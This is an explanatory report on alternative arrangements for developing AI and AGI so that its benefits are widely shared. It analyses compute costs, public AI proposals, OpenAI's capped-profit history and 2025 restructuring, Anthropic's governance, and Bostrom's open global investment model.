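# Alternative ways to develop AI and AGI so that the benefits are widely shared, and their limits

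## How AGI is being built now, and what sharing its benefits could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. A handful of companies are trying to build it. They train very large models, sell access to them, and use the revenue, along with large sums from investors, to train the next ones. More than a billion people already use AI, so some of the benefit has spread. People disagree about whether the rest will spread too once AI can do most paid work. Governments, nonprofits and academics have proposed or set up other ways to organise AI development, to replace or supplement the current one.

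### A few companies, private money, paid access

Developers pay for computing power ("compute") both to train a model and to run it. During training, specialised chips process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and every answer uses more compute. Most leading developers keep their weights on servers they control and charge customers a subscription or a fee based on how much text they send and receive. They often offer a limited free version as well.

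Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's costs and hardware, estimates that five developers made up the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. It puts their combined share of the world's AI compute at probably under half. Compute is more concentrated by country. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute used to develop and run frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

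The cost of training frontier AI models has risen steeply. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting electricity and the share of the chips' price attributed to that run. The cost of such models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier* that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

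The final training run is also the smaller part of what developers spend on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which only around $500 million went into the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese developers showed the same pattern, with final runs taking about 23 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. A budget for one training run would therefore cover roughly a tenth to a quarter of the compute a government will need, unless it can skip the experiments by copying what worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu found signs of that saving at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

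Epoch AI measures AI data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The largest site had 100,000 in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026); the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. These data center figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and similar sources, and could be off by about a third. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

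In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company mainly blamed compute it had bought on expensive short-term contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue is growing so fast that this comparison will soon be out of date, but few governments could consider risking that much public money.

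### Four kinds of benefit

"Sharing the benefits of AI" can mean at least four things. People may get to use the system. They may get income from it, as shareholders or through a tax or dividend. They may be able to build with it by adapting a model to their own language or trade and running the result themselves. And they may get a say in decisions about it, such as what the developer trains next or whose access it cuts off.

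Each can come without the others. A tutor in Nairobi who plans her lessons with a free chatbot has the use of it, but she owns no shares, so she receives nothing if the developer's profits multiply. The company also doesn't consult her if it changes what the chatbot will discuss. A retired teacher in Ohio who has never opened a chatbot may own a small share of the same developer through a pension fund, which gives him only income. A programmer who downloads a model with published weights can build on it but has no vote on the next version.

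Governments and large firms can also be in the tutor's position. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost tools they had built into their work. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

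Moral arguments for sharing do not always cover all four kinds either. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They think people probably also have a right to a say in governing the technology, but they treat this as a separate claim and do not defend it. They base the claim to material benefit on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where one is born, the knowledge humanity has built up in common, and injustice in the world economy. They concede that the human-rights argument weakens once basic needs are met, and that in most cases AI is not yet needed to meet them.

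Two of their historical examples show why the kind of benefit matters. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Their own patients benefited from the forceps, but no other surgeon could make them. Volvo opened its patent on the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. Any carmaker could then build the belt without paying royalties, and drivers around the world were soon using it. However, a carmaker needed only webbing and a buckle to make use of Volvo's patent, while somebody who receives the weights of a frontier model needs a great many chips to use them.

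### Why markets may undersupply some AI

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) sets out the standard two-by-two table, in which smartphones are private goods (rival and excludable) and street lighting is a public good (neither), and stresses that both properties vary by degree. The parts of an AI system land in different cells:

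| | Owner can keep people out | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | An hour on an AI chip | A free public chatbot that slows down at busy times |
| **Non-rival** | Weights on the developer's own servers | Weights published for download |

A model's weights are non-rival because one person's copy takes nothing from another's. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) counts inference as rival whenever serving an additional user consumes capacity or energy, which it always does on present hardware. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, therefore class frontier models as "impure public goods" and compare them to a lighthouse. Every ship in sight can use the light, but somebody has to collect dues from shipowners to keep it burning, and it matters a good deal who collects them.

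A market can exclude people who would gain more from an AI service than it costs to run. Suppose a tutoring session uses 10 cents of compute and the company charges 30 because it must also recover what it spent on training. A pupil who values the session at 20 cents goes without. Making sessions free would lead to too many of them, since pupils who value one at 5 cents would still use 10 cents of compute. A price of 10 cents would give the right number of sessions but leave the company with no way to pay for training.

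Now suppose each session is also worth 15 cents to people other than the pupil, such as a future employer or a younger brother. A pupil who values it at 5 cents should have it, because its total value of 20 cents exceeds its 10-cent cost, but she will not buy it even at that price. Competition can reduce the first loss by shrinking the company's margin, but only a subsidy or a gift can fix this second one.

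*Photons = Tokens* (2026) extends the second point to all compute. Markets gather information about what people will pay for better than any planner could, but they steer compute towards commercially valuable questions and away from basic science, public health and education, where much of the value goes to people who are not paying. The paper's remedies include direct public investment, like that which governments already make in research.

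Zhang and Zhang (2025) make a parallel argument about openness in *Beyond Private or Public*. They analyse a developer that decides how tightly to restrict its model. It tightens restrictions until the extra profit from doing so equals what it loses in future growth of its users, technology and reputation. It leaves out the gains to outsiders who learn from the model or build on it, so it ends up more closed than is best for society. This conclusion holds only if the benefits of openness to outsiders outweigh the harms, which is far from obvious for a model that can help people break into computer systems. Zhang and Zhang also describe language models as serving millions at "near-zero marginal cost", which fits copying the weights much better than running the service. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, although part of that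 went on research.

### The case for leaving it to the market

Many people look at the same facts and see no need for an alternative. Free and cheap products have reached more than a billion people in about four years. Developers also compete on price. Nolan notes that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time too. Better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026. If the data centres turn out to be a mistake, shareholders and lenders take the first losses.

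Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, want to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI." In *Built for broad benefit*, they describe the company's central task as making advanced AI abundant and affordable. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed daily life as it spread from town to town. Electricity is an awkward precedent for leaving distribution to the market, since most American farms got power only after the federal government began lending money for rural lines in 1935.

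The case for relying on the market is strong when the benefit to be shared is the use of AI. An alternative that offers people a chatbot has to be better than the free ones they already have, or serve people whom those do not reach. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a figure of two billion people without internet access, for whom the price of a subscription hardly matters.

The case is much weaker on income. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects that the gains from AGI, if left to the market, would go mainly to those who own capital and control the technology. National governments can tax and redistribute within their borders, but no established institution does this on a large scale between countries. If a model undercuts a country's main exports, cheap access to that model would do little to make up for the lost income.

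On control, Tan and colleagues answer that "access is not governance", because a company can withdraw a product or change its terms whenever it likes. Their example is Alibaba, which ended free access to its Qwen Code programming tool in April 2026. Competition offers some protection, because a user who loses one tool can often switch to another. It offers less when a government orders the withdrawal, as in June 2026, or when all the substitutes come from the same two countries. Falling costs also help, but what becomes cheaper is an earlier year's capability, which is enough for a tutor but perhaps not for a hospital under attack from somebody with the newest model.

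### The case for public AI

One group of responses is called public AI, meaning systems that public or nonprofit bodies build or run, for public use and under public accountability. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir also count utility-style regulation of private developers as public AI. They cite as precedents ARPANET, the US defence network from which the internet grew, and NASA's space research. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for three properties: components that anyone may use and audit, stated public-interest goals, and democratic control through oversight, funding or production. Hardly any project will fully have all three, because almost everyone depends on commercial chips, so the essay ranks projects on six levels and recommends moving up them where feasible. It is easier to start with data and models than with compute.

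Tan and colleagues argue that public money has to cover inference, further training and upkeep as well as the first version of a model, because published weights that few people can afford to run help only a small elite.

Advocates differ on how ambitious to be. Tan and colleagues want people to have "competitive" models. *Public AI* says the goal should not be infrastructure that competes with commercial systems, but it also calls for public models as close as possible to the frontier. Those would be hard to build without competing with companies for chips and engineers.

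The standard objection to public technology projects is that they are slow, struggle to attract talent and come under the control of interest groups. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern but cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as counterexamples. None of those had to keep pace with private rivals spending $10 billion a quarter, so the reply works better for a public body that serves neglected languages or public services than for one that tries to build the most advanced AI. Their stronger argument is that governments already buy a great deal of AI and could attach public-interest conditions to the money.

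### Four questions for any arrangement

Four questions make the alternatives comparable with the companies and with one another.

Investors, lenders and customers fund the companies trying to build AGI. How much money a project has largely determines what it can attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, and that running models on domestic infrastructure for government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions. Training a frontier model costs billions, and the cost rises every year.

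A company's directors and controlling shareholders decide how it develops AI, within limits that a government can tighten at short notice. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations that control the compute also set the agenda for what is built and evaluated, so a project with an admirable charter may have less freedom than it appears to if it depends on another organisation's chips.

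A claim that the benefits of AI are widely shared has to specify which benefits and who receives them. "Free for everyone" usually means that people can use a model without paying, provided they have an internet connection and speak a language the model handles well.

**Does the sharing last?** The more valuable the technology becomes, the more someone stands to gain by changing the terms on which others share in it. Funding can also run out. Woodward and Rogoyski consider even the frontier companies fragile, because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings and depends on continued market confidence. Public and nonprofit projects depend on the next budget or grant. If one trains a good model but cannot afford a successor, commercial models will soon overtake it.

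## OpenAI: a company under a nonprofit

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity that aimed to build AGI. It had no shareholders, and its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 and again in 2025, both times mainly because it needed more capital than its existing structure could attract. The charity still controls the company but owns only about a fifth of it, and its claim on very large profits is much weaker than OpenAI promised in 2019.

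### From donations to capped profits

A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody can invest in it for a return. OpenAI therefore relied on donations at first. Its backers pledged $1 billion in 2015 but had given about $130 million by 2019, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly 40 times that amount on research compute in 2024 alone.

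In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in compute and staff over the following years. It knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first, so it devised a "capped-profit" company. Each investor and employee agreed in advance to a limit on what they could earn. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

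Very few start-up investments return 100 times the original stake, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Its leaders had that case in mind, and expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than the partnership would owe its investors and staff. Ordinary commercial success would mostly reward investors, and the public would benefit from the cap if OpenAI built AGI and made a fortune from it.

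The partnership's rules protected the mission in other ways. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles, came first even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts.

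The nonprofit was also supposed to govern AGI once it existed, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites this testimony. A former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups wrote the statement for Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. Microsoft, a major investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI at all.

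### The end of the caps

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Investors considered suing, and most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who removed him had left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the board of a company that constantly needs new capital and scarce engineers can't easily defy its investors and staff.

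A year later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires directors to weigh a public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have run charitable programmes in health care, education and science, but would have had no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then spent nearly a year in talks with the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), acknowledges that the company made several changes as a result. The final version left the nonprofit in control.

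OpenAI later dropped the caps. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, Altman wrote in May 2025 that they had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world of many great AGI companies. Investors also had a reason to want them gone, because the caps limited the returns of early backers such as Khosla Ventures and would have kept newer ones such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank from making major gains, according to Muppidi's *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart*.

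These two reasons are hard to reconcile. If many companies compete to sell AGI, their profits should be modest and seldom reach the caps, so removing the caps would cost the public little. But then investors would have had little reason to object to them. Their objections suggest that they saw a real chance of earning more than the caps allowed. With the caps in place, the excess would have gone to the nonprofit.

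The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, whose ordinary shares can rise in value without limit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent of these shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the other 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later if the share price rises enough.

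The change did bring in capital. OpenAI (2026) announced five months later that it had raised $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion.

In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees in the partnership, said it was focusing exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. By March 2026 it was taking in $2 billion a month, selling advertisements and planning a "superapp". Not For Private Gain objects that the business OpenAI created to fund its mission has become an end in itself. OpenAI sees no conflict. It argues that giving people useful tools early is the fastest way to spread AI's benefits, and it had more than 900 million weekly users to support this. That is a serious argument about use of the system, but wide use does not replace the income that the caps would have sent to the nonprofit.

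### What the nonprofit gave up

To compare what the nonprofit receives under the old and new rules, let V be the total that OpenAI ever pays its owners, C the most that investors and employees could claim under their caps, and s the nonprofit's share of the ordinary stock. Under the old rule, the nonprofit receives V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. Under the new rule, it receives sV.

The two rules pay the same when V − C = sV, which means V = C / (1 − s). If C is $100 billion and s is 26 per cent, that happens at about $135 billion. Below that point the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares, and above it the old rule pays more:

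| Total paid to owners (V) | Nonprofit's part, old rule | Nonprofit's part, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit traded a claim on enormous profits for a steadier claim on moderate ones. Even a small chance of enormous profits makes the trade expensive. If OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise paid out $100 billion, the nonprofit would receive $490 billion on average under the old rule and about $153 billion under the new one.

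However, the $100 billion is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its caps. C would also have grown with every funding round. If the investors who put in $122 billion in early 2026 had accepted a cap of five times their money, they alone would have added $610 billion to C, and the two rules would have paid the nonprofit the same at about $960 billion. The nonprofit also reportedly held about 2 per cent of the equity under the old structure, which might have earned it a little even below the caps.

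The bigger simplification is treating V as the same under both rules. OpenAI argues that it could not raise enough money with the caps in place, so the capped company would have been worth much less. Before the deal closed, it also argued that the nonprofit's resources would grow along with the business. On the figures above, a payout of $1 trillion under the new rule leaves the nonprofit better off only if the capped company would have paid out less than $360 billion.

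Nobody can know whether OpenAI could have raised enough money if it had kept its caps on investors' returns. It raised money at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, and was reportedly seeking more at $340 billion a few months later, while the caps were still in force. But some of those investors were probably counting on OpenAI to remove the caps.

An advantage of the new rule is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. A nonprofit that is paid only after investors reach their caps might wait decades, whereas one with shares can sell some or borrow against them. Taylor emphasises this, saying the Foundation now has a direct route to major resources before AGI arrives. If AGI puts many people out of work, money available beforehand could be worth much more than a larger sum afterwards.

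The warrant gives the Foundation back some of its lost claim on very high profits. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional shares, and it gets more of them the higher the price is. The initial stake implied that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, so the threshold is a valuation of around $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI keeps issuing shares. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms, so outsiders cannot add the warrant to the table.

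Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. Since OpenAI says the warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, a delay of a few months should make little difference to the payout, but giving up a profitable line of research might. The ordinary shares create a milder form of the same incentive. Investors now gain from every extra dollar of profit, whereas under the caps they would have gained nothing more once they reached their limit.

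### How much the Foundation owns now

The 26 per cent figure is out of date, because OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock since October 2025 and each sale reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own. In February 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, not counting the money they were putting in. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion, or about 25 per cent of that valuation. When the round closed, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, and a stake worth the same amount would have been about 21 or 22 per cent.

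In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). This would have lowered the Foundation's share by a fraction of a percentage point and put the value of that share at roughly $260 billion to $275 billion. These figures are estimates because OpenAI's page on its structure still gives the October 2025 percentage, and stock for employees may have diluted the Foundation further.

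Each time the Foundation's stake is diluted, its share of any given payout under the new rule falls. At 21 per cent, it would get $210 billion out of $1 trillion, instead of $260 billion at 26 per cent. Dilution is not necessarily a loss, because if new investors pay a fair price, the Foundation owns a smaller part of a company that has more money.

Some critics think the stake was too small from the start. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that fair compensation for what the nonprofit gave up would have left it with more than half of the company. OpenAI responds that the nonprofit has the warrant in addition to its 26 per cent stake.

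OpenAI's tax filing for 2025 allows a rough check of that answer. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the *New York Times*, which obtained the filing, as reporting that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. If those rights are the warrant and the equity was still 26 per cent of the company, the two together were worth about 31 per cent, which is well short of half.

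### What the Foundation has given away

According to the filing, the Foundation had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It had started the year with about $14 million. During the year it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, around 0.02 per cent of its year-end assets.

This comparison is unfair to the Foundation, because the restructuring closed in late October and left it only two months of 2025 to spend its new wealth. Nearly all of its 2025 giving came in December, when it gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations across the United States, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, the effects of AI on jobs, children's mental health and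 other causes (Fortune, 2026).

By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved about $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. The amount paid out exceeds what OpenAI's original backers had given by 2019, but the $1 billion approved is about 0.6 per cent of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The Foundation does not count as a private foundation. If it did, US law would require it to pay out about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, or more than $8 billion. It has also committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" (protection against the risks of AI), without setting a deadline. At $1 billion a year, paying out that sum would take until about 2050.

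One obstacle is that nearly all the wealth is in OpenAI stock. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of it exists on paper and is not cash available for grants. The shares would be easier to sell if the public could buy them, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. But Altman later said the listing would not happen in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

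Until the Foundation sells its OpenAI equity, its ability to give depends on how well a single company does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. If OpenAI's valuation halved, so would the Foundation's wealth. An ordinary endowment would spread that risk by buying other assets.

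The Foundation's first 208 grants all went to groups in one rich country. Medical research could help people everywhere if they can get the resulting treatments, but a person in Lagos or Dhaka has no claim on the Foundation's money and no vote on how to spend it. Not For Private Gain also warns that the Foundation may prefer causes that suit the company. For example, the Foundation could pay for job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT, or avoid funding safety research that might find dangers in OpenAI's models.

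### Who controls the company

In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states had to be satisfied before the restructuring could go ahead without a fight in court. They agreed not to object in return for 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain sets these out in detail, and the most important are:

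- On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The Foundation can have access to the Group's research, models and employees.
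- A majority of the Group's directors must be independent of its management.
- The Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff every quarter.
- OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights, and pay for experts if the attorneys general want help assessing it.

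Not For Private Gain argues that this is much better than the plan of December 2024, though worse than what existed before. The Foundation no longer manages the business and has no special right to govern AGI. OpenAI has readopted its Charter, including the promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. However, the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

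The safety rule's limits matter for benefit sharing because the rule does not cover the decisions that determine who gets to use a model. Directors must put the mission first when they decide whether a model is safe to release. But when they decide what to charge for it, which countries to serve or how much to offer for free, they may weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, as the directors of any public benefit corporation may.

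The most common criticism is that the Foundation's control is nominal because the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board meetings without a vote. Within a year, a second director was also to serve only on the Foundation's board, leaving six of the eight on both.

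These directors have to supervise themselves. They owe their loyalty to the public when acting for the Foundation, but on most matters at the Group they must also consider investors. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the Group, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them will be effectively meaningless. It also questions whether even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that formed in response to OpenAI's plans, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

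OpenAI replies that the overlap is deliberate. It says shared directors avoid fragmented governance and keep the mission and the business aligned, and that the Foundation can replace the Group's directors at any time. Taylor calls the arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The concern about fragmentation has some merit, since two boards at odds could paralyse a company during a safety emergency. But a separate nonprofit is useful because it can disagree with the business, and a board that shares most of its members with the business will rarely do so.

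Shareholders have some power over the board too. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of them in any twelve months. When the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, removing a director against its wishes took the votes of about 90 per cent of the other shares. Now that it holds 21 per cent, it takes about 84 per cent. That is still hard to reach, but the Foundation's protection weakens every time OpenAI sells new stock, and the company will probably need to sell a lot more.

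The attorneys general may be a better safeguard than the board, because they can take the Foundation's directors to court for neglecting the mission and do not depend on OpenAI for money. But they are elected state officials with many other duties, and they would have to judge technical decisions at a company with thousands of employees. For much the same reason, Not For Private Gain calls for the Safety and Security Committee to have its own full-time staff and outside experts.

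### Anthropic's trust and pledges

Anthropic has tried to separate control from ownership more cleanly. It is also a public benefit corporation, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less of a personal stake in its profits than most company directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) described the arrangement after Anthropic filed to go public. The trust's power has no end date, though Anthropic can amend it.

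Anthropic's founders control almost everything apart from those board elections. The seven of them jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote. They lose it only if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. People who buy Anthropic stock will therefore share in its profits but have almost no say in how it is run. Proposals to spread AI shares around the world may likewise give people little control over AI companies.

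Anthropic has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Instead, each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without giving up the special share. The pledges could amount to a very large sum, but they cover only the founders' own holdings, and other investors keep their returns, which have no cap. The founders can also choose their causes and timing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has to use its shares for a charitable purpose, under the supervision of two attorneys general.

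## Open global investment: shares in AGI companies held around the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies develop AGI and that people, pension funds and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them. The country that hosts the companies, probably the United States, would regulate them and promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the current situation already roughly fits this description, and that improving it may be better than replacing it with a government project. In an August 2025 preface, he added that he did not have very high conviction in the model and wanted people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

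### How the model works

The model has five elements:

- Companies sell shares widely, including to investors in rival states, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country.
- Governments and companies reduce the risk of expropriation, which means a state taking a company from its shareholders or taxing away most of its value.
- The companies adopt stronger internal governance than most large firms have, for example boards that meet more often and have more resources for oversight.
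- The host government sets safety rules. It can block a product or halt work on more advanced models, and it might form a partnership with a company.
- Countries add international agreements wherever they can reach them.

Investors provide the money, so the model needs no public budget. This is a big practical advantage, given what large data centres cost.

A company can divide profits and voting control differently among its shareholders. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone in the world could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy Class B shares, with ten votes each, or Class C shares, with 1,000. Founders might also receive Class C shares.

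Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If a single company were preferred, the host government could subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy those rivals. A company without close rivals could pause for safety work without being overtaken. Several companies would compete on price, which would reduce shareholders' profits but benefit customers.

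### Comparison with government projects

Bostrom compares his model with those of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb; CERN, a physics laboratory that European states run together; and Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which member states held shares.

| Model for AGI | Who has a stake | Who would support or resist it | How fast it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
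| Open global investment | Anyone with money to invest | Companies keep their projects, and foreign elites can buy in | Can start now, under existing company law |
| Manhattan Project | One country | Companies lose their projects, and rival states have more reason to race | Fast, once a government funds it |
| CERN | Member states | Other powers may like it better, but companies lose out | Slow to negotiate, and perhaps slow to run |
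| Intelsat | Member states, roughly by how much they invest and use | States earn a return, but companies may get only contract work | Slow, because it needs a treaty |

Bostrom assesses inclusiveness using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national AGI project and nobody else had any, the worldwide Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

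If a fraction p of the world's people own everything in equal parts and the rest own nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p. Under the American project, 4 per cent of people would own everything. Global share ownership is as unequal as a world where 8 to 10 per cent of people own everything in equal parts. By this measure, open investment is about twice as inclusive as nationalisation, but it still leaves most people with next to nothing.

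The estimate also assumes that AGI shares would be spread like shares in general, but founders and early investors own large parts of the leading AI companies. Taxes could spread the gains more widely, because governments in many countries would tax their own residents' dividends and capital gains and could spend the money on people who own no shares.

Bostrom's argument about incentives is stronger. A senator or a foreign billionaire who owns shares in an AGI company has a personal reason to oppose seizing or sabotaging it. Rival states would also lose less by coming second if they owned part of the winner. Bostrom concedes that this would not make them give up their own projects today, though it might make them less desperate. However, this protection comes from giving rich and powerful people a stake, so what might help the arrangement last also favours those who already have capital.

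### What a billion dollars would buy

Suppose a country of 50 million people buys 0.1 per cent of an AGI company worth $1 trillion. The shares cost $1 billion, or $20 a person. If the company grows to $10 trillion and the country still owns 0.1 per cent, its holding is worth $10 billion, or $200 a person.

The country would probably own less than 0.1 per cent by then, because AI companies keep selling new stock to pay for compute. If those sales diluted its stake by a fifth, the stake would be worth $8 billion, or a one-off $160 a person. To pay everyone $1,000 a year from a fund that spends 5 per cent of its value annually, the country would need $1 trillion of stock. Even without dilution, it would have had to buy 10 per cent of the company at the start, for $100 billion.

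It would also have had to buy early. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to a reported $1.25 trillion in November 2026, and the public still could not buy its shares. Bostrom recognises that AI companies have reasons to stay private, such as keeping secrets from competitors and keeping founders in control. He suggests that a listed holding company could own part of a private developer, letting ordinary investors buy in indirectly.

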